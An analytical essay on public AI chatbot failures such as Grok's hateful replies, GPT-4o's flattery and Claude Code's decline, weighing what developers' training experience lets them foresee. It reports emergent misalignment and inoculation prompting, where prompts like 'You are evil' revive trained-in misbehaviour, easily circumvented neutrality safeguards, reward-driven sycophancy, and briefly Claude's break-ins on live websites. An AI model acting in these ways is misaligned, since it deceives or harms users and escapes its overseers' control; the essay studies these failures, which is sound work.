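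The three lines xAI blamed told Grok to speak bluntly, match the tone of the post, and reply like a human. These are instructions about manner, so they resemble persona prompts more than safety prompts. If instructions about manner change a model's processing a lot while instructions about safety barely change it, a line on tone could plausibly override a model's other values, as xAI said had happened. The study doesn't prove this. It never tested a tone instruction that conflicted with a safety instruction, it didn't include Grok, and the values xAI meant may have come from training rather than the prompt.

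A model can also match a user's tone without adopting the user's opinions. In an exchange from *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of conversations on X, a user insulted Grok and asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok replied in equally profane slang and correctly explained that heat was acting on the muscle proteins. One exchange doesn't show how often tone and content stay separate. A test of the tone instruction would have to score tone and content separately, or it would count every rude answer as a failure of values.

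### Prompts that change what a model learns

Developers also use system prompts during training, where the wording can affect the finished weights. Suppose a company has thousands of useful programming examples, but some contain security holes. Training on insecure code can make a model behave badly well outside programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In inoculation prompting, the developer puts an instruction asking for insecure code before the training examples, then removes it before release. Because the instruction already leads the model to write insecure code, training is less likely to teach the model to do so unprompted.

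Two papers from October 2025 describe the method under the same main title. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* sketches the mechanism mathematically. It uses a number *k* for how far a change that the model learns under one prompt carries over to other prompts, where *k* = 1 means that it carries over completely.

In an invented example, the fault appears in 90% of the training answers. Before training, the model produces it 10% of the time without the instruction and 80% of the time with it. Ordinary training has to raise the rate by 80 points, but training with the instruction has to raise it by only 10. If *k* = 1, the released model produces the fault 20% of the time instead of 90%.

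A good instruction in this scheme strongly brings out the fault but not the skill that the developer wants to teach. If it also brought out the skill, the model would learn less of that too. Developers can compare candidate instructions by running the model with each one before training, which takes far less compute than a training run.

The fault remains, though. In the other paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), researchers trained a model on insecure code under a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. Without a system prompt, the finished model rarely misbehaved. The prompt "You are evil" brought the bad behaviour back, and even "You write secure code" brought back some of it.

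That last prompt would be harmless on most models, and a reviewer could read it many times without seeing a problem. Someone who knew how this model had learned to program would have better reason to test it. In this case, writing a safe prompt depends partly on knowing how the model was trained. But a developer could write down the relevant fact by keeping a list of the prompts it used in training and giving it to whoever reviews the product.

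A refinement tries to stop such accidental triggers. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), only the training examples that contain the unwanted trait receive the inoculation prompt. The clean examples are divided about equally among four other kinds of prompt:

- neutral prompts, from a list of 50 that includes having no system prompt at all;
- short statements unrelated to either trait;
- prompts that mean the opposite of the inoculation prompt;
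- prompts that directly negate its exact words.

Training under this mixture gives the model practice at behaving well under many prompts, including some that closely resemble the dangerous one.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating how training changes a prompt's effect. Before post-training, the researchers trained an openly available Nvidia model with 120 billion weights on synthetic documents about an invented "quarantine" mode, in which AI systems may misbehave but outside which they still behave well. They then trained it to give reckless financial, medical and sporting advice under a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. A comparison model received the same advice training with the same system prompt wording, but had never seen the documents.

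When the researchers tested both models without the quarantine prompt, the first gave risky advice 21% of the time and the comparison model 49%. On broader tests of misconduct, the rates were 17% and 41%. The prompt had protected only the first model, because only that model had learned beforehand what the words meant. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the first model also represented the name of the mode as a single new token.

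The result did not hold up reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and prompts similar to those used in the advice training could still set off bad behaviour. Ordinary inoculation prompting was better at preventing risky advice and did about as well on the broader tests. O'Brien and colleagues worked mostly at Geodesic Research, with one co-author at OpenAI and one at the UK AI Security Institute, so a person can acquire this kind of skill without running a frontier developer's training.

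Inoculation may also explain why ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The Nerdy prompt may not have accounted for these mentions well enough to keep training from making them a general habit.

### Comparisons of finished chatbots

Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six companies' models on antisemitic and extremist claims. Swindle, in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*, lists the overall scores out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. These scores are not enough to conclude that Grok's model was unusually ready to go along with hateful posts, or that the retired lines would have done less harm to Claude.

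The scores only weakly support that. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’* quotes the criterion as whether a model could "detect and educate against harmful or false theories". A chatbot that accurately summarised a hateful document without adding a warning would score badly even if it endorsed nothing. Llama finished only ten points above Grok. The index also covers anti-Zionist claims, which Gizmodo points out are different from antisemitic ones.

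ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics, in five forms: survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and images. Grok's performance depended heavily on the form of the task. It did almost perfectly on survey questions about anti-Jewish and anti-Zionist bias, yet scored zero on 5 of the 15 tests. A test that used only survey questions would have missed the problem, and replies in a thread on X are much more like open conversation than survey answers.

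The ADL did not give the models a common system prompt and then change it, so differences in their scores could come from the weights, each company's instructions, or both. The tests also began after July, and by then xAI had released Grok 4 and rewritten @grok's prompt. The ADL cautions that its results reflect the models only at the time of testing.

For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots political quizzes and tried to get around their safeguards against taking sides. Most of the safeguards were easy to circumvent, except those of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that some products resist pressure from users better than others, but it does not show how they would respond to an instruction from their own operator, which models usually give more weight than a user's request.

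### The missing cross-model test

Researchers could test xAI's statement directly by running the three prompt lines it blamed on several companies' models. They would collect, say, 200 threads from X, half of them hostile and half ordinary, and keep the rest of the system prompt the same throughout. They would then include or omit each line, testing all eight combinations on the version of Grok that failed and on three other models. Five replies per condition, to allow for chance, would make 32,000 replies, about a seventh of the number of decisions in Litvak's benchmark. Raters who did not know which model or prompt had produced a reply would judge whether it endorsed hatred and, separately, whether it copied the thread's tone.

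If the lines made all four models much more hateful, xAI's statement would be true in its broad sense. If they had this effect only on Grok, the lines would still have triggered the failure, but something in Grok's training would have made it vulnerable. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read thinks it likely that a badly worded prompt and new or altered training data both contributed. If so, an older version of Grok might have withstood the same lines, so it would be useful to test several versions.

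The researchers would have to decide beforehand how to measure an interaction. Suppose the lines raised hateful replies from 1% to 20% on Grok and from 0.1% to 2% on another model. In percentage points, the effect on Grok was ten times as large. As a ratio, the effect was the same, because both rates increased twentyfold. Percentage points are better for judging harm to users, but a report that gave only one measure could make the models look very different or exactly alike.

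A December 2026 search of the web and research preprints found no published test of these lines on another company's model. The closest outside test covered only Grok. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used xAI's paid API to ask Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts it had used over time. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, but had moved about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, to the left.

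A research group could replay old prompts on four companies' models, just as a newspaper can on one. Statistical audits such as the one in *Don't Change My View* (2025) can also detect from a chatbot's answers alone that a hidden prompt may be steering it, but they don't show how another model would have responded. Outsiders would mainly struggle to reconstruct exactly what reached Grok in July 2025, because a program assembled part of the prompt. The version of the model that failed may also no longer be on sale. xAI is in a better position because it replayed the original threads while investigating the failure, and it could buy access to its competitors' models.

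## What a surprise shows about the knowledge of the people surprised

Running Grok's three retired prompt lines on several companies' models would show how much the choice of model mattered in July 2025, but not what anyone at xAI had expected the lines to do. Judging the staff from the failure also requires knowing what they could have learned from training a model, whether that would have helped them foresee the trouble, and how well people without that experience would have predicted it.

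### What could be tacit about training a model

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell, which is the best-known statement of the idea of tacit knowledge. Most people can recognize a friend's face but can't explain how they do it. An engineer who senses trouble in a training curve may be in the same position. In a dispute about safety rules, it matters why she can't explain her suspicion, because only some obstacles disappear once a company decides to talk.

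The sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps it from being put into words. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* describes relational tacit knowledge as unspoken for no deep reason. Somebody may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the listener needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". People can put this kind into words, at least a bit at a time. Somatic tacit knowledge concerns what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bike, an example from Chicago Reference's description of Collins's book on the subject. Collins thinks science could in principle spell this out too. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society, and he sees no way to write it down given what we know now. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but only a member of the society can judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

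Much of what an engineer uses to judge a training run is probably relational knowledge, which could be shared but hasn't been. Suppose a bump in the training curve worries her because she has seen four earlier runs fail after a similar one. Her company doesn't publish its failed runs, and she may never have written down what they had in common because everyone on her team already knew. An inspector with the right to see the records and question the team could recover most of this knowledge. Some of her skill may be closer to a trained eye. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* quotes a report on a nuclear warhead whose makers tried several instruments for checking that a metal surface was clean and found none as good as the human eye. But a training curve is already a series of numbers, so a program might learn to recognise whatever she recognises in it.

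Choosing reward signals depends more on collective knowledge. Someone has to know where encouragement turns into flattery, or when a frank answer becomes a cruel one. Nobody can write a complete rule for this, and it is the part of the job that training models teaches least, so a teacher or a nurse may know it as well as any engineer does. Engineers contribute knowledge of how a model will exploit the gap between a score and what the score was meant to reward. Developers can record that knowledge case by case, as OpenAI did when it explained how thumbs-up ratings had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

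The OpenAI testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly "off" seem to have used both kinds of knowledge. They needed a sense of tone, which is collective knowledge, and a memory of how earlier versions responded, which anyone could acquire by using those versions for as long as the testers had.

Collins points out that the three kinds usually occur together and look alike to someone who lacks them, because learning any of them requires contact with someone who has it. In the 1970s he studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and he later concluded that much of their tacit knowledge had been relational. An outsider to a frontier developer has the same difficulty telling the kinds apart, because a trade secret and a skill that nobody can put into words both look like something the company has not explained.

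An unexplained feeling can also be wrong. According to *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, how good an intuitive judgement is likely to be depends on how predictable the environment is and how much chance the person has had to learn its patterns. An engineer who watches many training runs often finds out within days whether a worrying curve led to a failure, so her feeling about the next one may well be right. But the effects of a new reward signal can take months to appear, as they did with ChatGPT's goblins. Testers who sense a change in a chatbot's manner get even less reliable feedback, because if the company acts on their doubts, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

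### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

Even knowledge that comes only from experience may be held by people other than frontier developers. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do. Collins himself is the standard example of interactional expertise. After long study of physicists searching for gravitational waves, he could "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk", in the words of a review in American Scientist.

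Deciding whether to stop a training run while it is underway takes contributory expertise, but questioning that decision a week later may take only interactional expertise. Collins and Evans add a third category, referred expertise, which people gain from related work and can use to manage or assess work they could not do themselves. An academic who has trained many small models would have some referred expertise when assessing a frontier developer, but it would be limited if, as Anthropic argues, large models differ in kind.

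Designing reward signals takes several kinds of contributor. Collins and Evans discuss the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills in 1986. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how their sheep and the rainwater behaved on the land, and government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argue that the two groups could have combined their knowledge if just one of them had been able to talk to the other in the other's terms. By the same reasoning, a psychiatrist who knew no reinforcement learning could help OpenAI reward better answers to people in distress, if someone at OpenAI had learned enough psychiatry to understand her.

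Heavy users resemble the farmers in their ability to notice a change in behaviour. They have no formal qualification, but they have long experience of one product in the conditions where it is used.

Collins and Evans also deny scientists special authority outside their own specialities. This applies to computer scientists who have never worked on large models, but also to people inside a frontier developer. Being able to keep a training run stable, for example, does not make someone an expert on how arguments on X become hostile.

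They also separate expertise from the right to a say. If London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms overnight, they would have gained the owners' rights, but the farmers would still have been the ones who knew about sheep. Frontier developers likewise have an owner's interest in AI rules regardless of what their staff know, so their record of surprises is evidence only about that knowledge.

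### Experts who were often surprised

Nuclear weapons designers are a useful comparison because they claimed a great deal of tacit knowledge and their predictions were often wrong. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections. They argued that if design stopped and nobody taught a new generation, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and a later generation would have to redo much of the work.

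MacKenzie writes in the book version of the study that by the late 1980s American designers had programs of up to a million lines that simulated a nuclear explosion. The designers told the two researchers that they still needed judgement to know which parts of the programs to trust, and that a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook on the craft but failed because the craft was "too dynamic".

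Yet tests "almost never hit the predicted numbers exactly". Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25% of it. Sometimes a bomb fell well short for reasons they could not explain, and sometimes a program gave the right answer and they did not know why. These surprises don't show that a physics graduate could have predicted the yields just as well, because people can know far more than anyone else about a subject and still be surprised by it.

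The history of the bomb's spread supports the designers only in part. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. The team spent some of that time producing plutonium, but also had to repeat the Americans' calculations and experiments. But the first tests by later nuclear states all seem to have succeeded, mostly without much personal contact with earlier teams. MacKenzie accepts that this is evidence against a strong version of the argument. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

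The designers had reasons to emphasise their own judgement. MacKenzie notes that some of their testimony was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, and that it could also have been an elite justifying itself because its jobs were at risk. Frontier developers have a similar interest when they ask for a large part in writing the rules that will bind them.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because prompts are much easier to test than weapons. Weapons designers depended on judgement because tests were few and expensive, and because an explosion destroys nearby instruments almost at once. A company that runs a chatbot can try a new prompt on a thousand old conversations in an afternoon. Judgement should matter most where tests are most expensive, as with a large training run or a new combination of rewards. This strengthens the case for insiders who train models. It also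 makes their prompt failures harder to excuse, since they could have found most of the problems by testing, without any foresight.

### Three views of configuration failures

On one view, configuration failures are irrelevant to what insiders know about training because they test other skills. Deciding who may edit a live prompt is office procedure, and sending a request to the right server is ordinary programming. If a hospital's pharmacy mislabels a bottle, nobody concludes that its surgeons can't operate. xAI came close to this view in its account of Grok's July failure, as did Anthropic when it blamed the software around Claude. Neither company was making a point about expertise, but their defenders can use these accounts to make one. They can add that the people who trained Grok may never have seen the prompt that went live on 7 July.

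That defence works for unapproved edits and routing errors. It works less well for a badly chosen prompt, because a prompt's effect depends on the model, as it did in Litvak's email experiment. Somebody who knew how each of those models had learned to treat suspicious messages might have expected the difference. Anyone who uses the defence also has to concede that, if running a chatbot safely takes skills people don't learn by training models, then having trained a frontier model gives a person no special authority over prompts, search or release procedures, where many of the public failures began.

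Critics can reply that configuration failures are direct evidence against insiders' expertise. Safety rules govern the products people use, which include the instructions as well as the model. Post-training largely teaches a model how to respond to instructions, so if experience with it helps people predict anything, it should help them predict what their own model will do when told to match the tone of a hateful post. People who cannot predict this for a model already on their servers have a weak claim to predict the dangers of models they have not yet built. Some online critics of Anthropic's 2023 strategy statement made the related argument that a company which expected larger models to surprise it should first show that it understood the models it had.

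A failure is evidence of bad forecasting only if somebody made a forecast, or should have. Nobody at xAI knew that the retired lines had got into the prompt. The person who writes a prompt may also never have trained a model. Anthropic did expect Claude Code's word limit to be harmless, but that forecast should be compared with an outsider's, and most programmers would probably also have thought it harmless to ask a model to write less between steps. The critics are right that Anthropic's experience did not prevent the mistake, but they have not shown that the experience was worthless.

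The failures can also count partly in insiders' favour, because insiders could explain them. Anthropic's engineers separated a rounding error from a compiler bug. OpenAI's researchers traced mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations to a reward for a personality that few people used. A company without expertise would have had complaints but no idea where to look for the cause. Clive Chan of OpenAI took a similar view of Anthropic's compiler bug when he remarked on how hard such infrastructure is. Weapons designers learned in much the same way, by adjusting their programs after each test until the results fitted.

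Insiders' explanations are hard to credit as expertise because they come after the event and draw on records nobody else has. To show that they have more than access, insiders would have to explain failures better than outsiders with the same material, and outsiders have sometimes found a cause with much less. An explanation earns more credit if it leads to a prediction that could have failed. xAI's explanation met this test, since the company's repair could have failed when it replayed the offending threads. The first explanation from inside OpenAI for GPT-4o's flattery, that the system prompt caused it, lasted only a few days.

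The critics' view is the most persuasive of the three for misjudged prompts and failures that began in training. Even in these cases, a single failure is weaker evidence than someone reading the headlines would think.

### How far one surprise should move an opinion

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much. The hypothesis is that insiders have useful predictive knowledge, meaning that people who have trained a frontier model can foresee its behaviour better than skilled people who haven't. A reader might start by giving this a 50% chance of being true. How far a given failure should change that estimate depends on how likely the failure would be if the hypothesis were true, compared with if it were false. All the figures below are illustrative.

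| Failure | Chance of it if insiders have the knowledge | Chance of it if they don't | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised edit | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Misjudged prompt | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| Surprise from training | 10% | 20% | 33% |

For the misjudged prompt, the reader multiplies each chance by the starting 50%, which gives 5% and 7.5%. Dividing the first number by the sum of both (5 ÷ 12.5) gives the new belief, 40%. The unauthorised edit does not change the belief, because knowing how models learn does not stop a colleague from editing a file. A training surprise counts for more than a misjudged prompt because knowing how models learn should help most in training.

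If failures were independent, six misjudged prompts would lower the reader's confidence that the developers have the knowledge from 50% to about 8%, since each multiplies the odds by two thirds, but failures often share a cause. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves a similar point about experts who agree with one another. If a second expert is just as likely to follow the first whether the first is right or wrong, the second opinion adds no evidence. Likewise, a second failure is new evidence only if, given the first, it is still less likely among people who have the knowledge than among people who lack it. Goblins appeared in several of OpenAI's models, but one reward seems to have started the habit, so they are closer to one surprise than to several.

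Unreported successes distort the calculation in the other direction, because companies explain prompts that go badly wrong but rarely mention those that behave as expected. Suppose a company changes its prompt 20 times in a year and misjudges one change. By the table's figures, each of the 19 good changes raises the odds by a factor of 0.90 ÷ 0.85, and together they outweigh the failure. The reader should end the year at about 66%, more confident in the insiders than at the start. With three misjudged changes out of 20, the figure would be about 44%. Developers don't publish the total number of changes, so a reader who sees only the failures can't tell either of these years from a much worse one.

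Companies also choose how to explain their failures, and readers should trust an explanation somewhat less when it comes from an interested party. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those paid for by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those paid for by drug companies. If a developer blamed one in five of its training surprises on an unauthorised edit, the chance of hearing that explanation would be 7% when insiders had the knowledge (5% from real edits plus a fifth of the 10% from training surprises) and 9% when they didn't. Hearing it should lower the reader's belief that they had the knowledge from 50% to about 44%, although an edit known to be real would not lower it at all. There is no evidence that xAI did this, but its statements are too short to rule it out. OpenAI's final account of GPT-4o is easier to believe,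 because the company gave up an explanation that reflected better on its training.

### Knowing more and knowing enough

"Insiders know more than outsiders" and "insiders know enough" are different claims, but people on both sides of the argument confuse them. Goldman treats expertise in general as largely comparative, but says that an expert must also pass some absolute threshold. If nearly everyone is full of false beliefs about a subject, a person who avoids a few of them is still not an expert. *What do experts know* gives the more familiar example of a student who has taken one college chemistry course. She knows more chemistry than most people, but nobody would call her a chemist.

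A surprise is much stronger evidence against the claim that insiders know enough than against the claim that they know more than outsiders. To continue with invented figures, suppose that a company that knows enough to be trusted with untested prompt changes misjudges only 1 in 100, and that a company that knows too little misjudges 10 in 100. If a reader is initially 50% confident that the company knows enough, one misjudged prompt lowers that confidence to about 9%. The same failure lowered the reader's confidence that insiders know more only to 40%, and it should not have lowered it at all if outsiders were just as likely to misjudge the prompt.

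How well experts need to predict results depends on the task. The designer of a simple, heavy nuclear bomb can get much of the physics somewhat wrong and still produce a large explosion. Modern American weapons work "near the cliff", where the same error could leave the first stage slightly too weak to set off the second. Likewise, an AI company can make do with modest foresight if it tests every prompt before release, but it needs much more if it asks people to take its word that a change is safe. The failures of 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence that no frontier developer has that much foresight.

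Such surprises are much weaker evidence on whether insiders know more than outsiders, because hardly anyone has compared the two groups. Goldman suggests how a layperson could compare them. Anybody may be able to check later a statement that only experts can assess today, such as a prediction that an eclipse will occur on a particular date. Engineers at a frontier developer and outside researchers could each write down what they expected a new prompt to do, seal their answers and open them after the tests. If the insiders did clearly better over a few dozen prompts, critics would have to accept that the insiders had learned something from experience, even if they were still wrong a third of the time. If they did no better, the companies could no longer cite experience as a reason to trust their forecasts about prompts, though they might still have an advantage in forecasting the effects of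 training.

Until somebody runs such a comparison, the evidence has to come from the incidents. For each one, the table below lists the knowledge that would have done most to prevent it and rates the incident as evidence about training knowledge, assuming the published accounts are right.

| Incident | Knowledge it mainly tests | Weight as evidence about training knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Google's advice to put glue on pizza, 2024 | Judging the quality of sources | Slight |
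| Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Control over who edits a prompt | None |
| Grok's South Africa replies, May 2025 | Control over edits, and perhaps predicting a prompt's effect | Slight, because the editor's aim is unknown |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Checking what text reaches the model, and predicting its effect | Some |
| Grok 4's surname, July 2025 | Foreseeing what the model would search for and believe | Some |
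| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | Predicting how training shapes a model's reasoning about its maker | Strong |
| Grok's flattery of Musk, November 2025 | Knowing how easily users can lead the model | Some, though the cause is unclear |
| Grok's sexualised images, by January 2026 | Deciding which uses and modes to allow | Slight |
| Grok Build's uploads of customers' code, 2026 | Ordinary software engineering | None |
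| Grok's strings of nonsense, August 2026 | Probably running the website's software | Probably none |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | Ordinary software testing | None |
| Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers, 2025 | Checking server settings before release | None |
| Claude's compiler bug, 2025 | Running large models on specialised chips | Slight, because reinforcement learning uses some of the same skills |
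| Codex switching languages, 2025 | Testing the software that restricts a model's output | Slight, for the same reason |
| Claude Code's lower default effort, 2026 | Knowing what customers want | None |
| Claude Code's erased reasoning, 2026 | Software testing under realistic use | None |
| Claude Code's word limit, 2026 | Predicting how an instruction affects a particular model | Some |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden restrictions, 2026 | Deciding how open to be with users | None |
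| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Predicting what several reward signals teach together | Strong |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–2026 | Predicting how a trained habit spreads | Strong |
| Claude's break-ins and actions on live websites, 2026 | Predicting what flawed practice tasks teach, and isolating tests from the internet | Strong for the model's persistence, none for the open connection |

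## Who noticed the faults and who explained them

Users noticed most of these faults before the companies did, but the companies supplied most of the explanations. Insiders may explain faults better because they understand their models, or only because they have the logs, prompts and training records. The difference matters for safety rules because a regulator can force a company to share its records but not its understanding of its models.

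### Who noticed first

X users were the first to spot Grok's problems in February and May 2025, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. When server faults damaged Claude's answers that August, users began complaining early in the month, and Anthropic opened an investigation near the end of it. In early March 2026, Anthropic started looking into complaints about Claude Code, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the faults. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

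Both times, Anthropic said the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Suppose a company gets an average of 2,000 complaints a day, and the number typically varies by 200. A fault that adds 100 complaints a day can't be detected from a single day's count. The extra 100 begins to stand out only after about 16 days, when the typical variation in the average has shrunk to 50. A customer who gives Claude the same kind of task every morning might notice the fault on the first day.

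She might also be wrong. On the day Anthropic published its postmortem, one customer complained that Claude Code had been barely usable for a couple of days, although the company had fixed the last of the three known faults by then. Outside measurements also disagreed. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security firm, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode was comparing two models, so its figures are weak evidence about whether the tool around them got worse.

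OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins before its release. They were the first to use the model, and they already knew the habit from its predecessors. Some users had been noticing it for at least a year, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard*, recalls that people had also been mocking OpenAI's models for flattery for months before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Noticing such habits takes attention and many hours of use, which people can have without ever having trained a model.

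Statistics can help detect faults too subtle for one person to notice. *Don't Change My View* adapts a test that compares two sets of a model's answers and flags a difference too large to attribute to chance, at a threshold the user chooses. An outsider could have used such a test, instead of reading thousands of replies, to show that Grok had changed, but would still not have known whether a prompt or new weights had caused the change.

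### An outside audit of Claude Code

In early April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted an audit of Claude Code on GitHub. It covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 thinking blocks (records of the model's reasoning) and 234,760 tool calls. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* (2026) quotes Laurenzo as saying that every senior engineer on the team had had similar experiences. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* points out that Claude wrote the report. The text also appears under the account of another developer, benvanik (2026), as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It describes work on four software projects between 30 January and 1 April.

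In early March Claude Code began leaving the model's reasoning out of its logs, and by 12 March the logs contained none. Each reasoning block still carried a signature, a long string of characters, and the audit used its length to estimate how much Claude had reasoned. According to McCanna's *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, the signature holds the reasoning in encrypted form, and only Anthropic has the key. But anyone can measure its length. In 7,146 older blocks with both a signature and readable text, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, out of a maximum of 1.

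By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March. Claude also read fewer files for each edit, down from 6.6 in the first two weeks to 2.0 after 8 March, and the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

Some of the audit's other evidence is weak. A script that detected Claude making excuses or stopping early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But its author had added each phrase in response to an incident, so the earlier zero may only mean that nobody had been counting. The work also changed, from at most three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March. The first two weeks contain about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 after 8 March. The audit also reports an 80-fold rise in requests to the model between February and March. But February's logs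 are probably incomplete, because they show 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts and a prompt normally triggers at least one request.

The audit suggests that Anthropic had begun to ration reasoning when its servers were busy. Before the reasoning disappeared from the logs, the typical signature was 2.6 times as long in the best hour of the day as in the worst. Afterwards, it was 8.8 times as long. But the 8.8 figure depends on an hour with only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the ratio is again about 2.6. Outsiders can check this from the published table.

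### How far Anthropic's account supports the audit

The audit's main claim was that quality fell as Claude Code began to hide its reasoning. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, writing as bcherny, answered that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw, and that the missing reasoning in the logs had probably skewed the analysis. He pointed to two other changes. On 9 February Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model controls how long it reasons, and in early March Anthropic lowered the default effort level.

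The audit's dates support him on the first point. More than 90% of the estimated fall in reasoning had happened by the end of February, before Claude Code hid any reasoning.

The same dates fit poorly with the causes named in Anthropic's postmortem, which are changes made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. The first came after most of the decline, the second affected only the last week of the logs, and the third came after the logs ended. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says that the symptoms in the audit align closely with the three causes. The symptoms do resemble what those causes would produce, but adaptive thinking, which the postmortem doesn't mention, fits the timing better.

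Cherny came close to conceding this in another comment, where he described five transcripts that a user had sent in. All the requests were set to high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny said the company was investigating and suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, and another got results about as poor as before. Anthropic may have later ruled this cause out, or fixed it without saying so.

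Laurenzo probably blamed the wrong change, but the audit seems to have measured a real decline that Anthropic's final account does not fully explain. Cherny needed only five transcripts to find a more likely cause, because he could see the effort level set for each request and which turns contained no reasoning. Laurenzo had to estimate the amount of reasoning from the length of an encrypted string, which arguably took more ingenuity.

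### Outside diagnoses of Grok

Outsiders correctly diagnosed Grok's South Africa replies before xAI explained them. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that somebody had probably put text about "white genocide" in front of users' messages. He argued that if xAI had altered the weights, the subject would have come up only in answers to relevant questions, and the change would have taken much longer to make. The second reason was better, since ChatGPT's goblin references came from its weights and still appeared in unrelated conversations. Mark Riedl also suspected the system prompt, but he didn't rule out that xAI had trained the model on new examples and it had overgeneralized from them.

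Outsiders did worse in July, if xAI's account is right. After brief testing on 8 July, the Anti-Defamation League blamed "the latest version of the Grok LLM", the language model itself, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). The posts seemed too extreme to Goedecke for a system prompt to produce, so Goedecke guessed that the cause was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward signal. Goedecke also expected some change to the prompt, and guessed that it contained a line mentioning MechaHitler.

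Many people suspected that Grok's Nazi rhetoric came from the line about "politically incorrect" claims that xAI had just deleted from its published prompt. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, says in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a shift in training was a more likely cause, though it was hard to be sure without knowing the training data. He said that if one line of a prompt was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, that would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. xAI's first statement had also said that the company could quickly find where training needed improvement.

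Days later xAI blamed three retired prompt lines instead. By xAI's account, Messing was right to doubt that the deleted line was the cause, since it was not among the three, but both he and Goedecke had overestimated the role of training. Goedecke was right to suspect prompt text that the public hadn't seen, but the real lines were much blander than the one he imagined. They still produced replies that he had thought too extreme for a prompt to cause.

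At least one of the three lines was missing from the published prompt, and neither man could rerun the failed threads with lines removed. With the full prompt and the same version of Grok, they could have run xAI's ablations themselves, since that takes patience and a budget but no experience of training models. They, like anyone willing to pay, could still have sent hostile threads to Grok 3 through xAI's API, along with the published prompt. If the model had behaved well, that would have suggested that something unpublished contributed to the failures.

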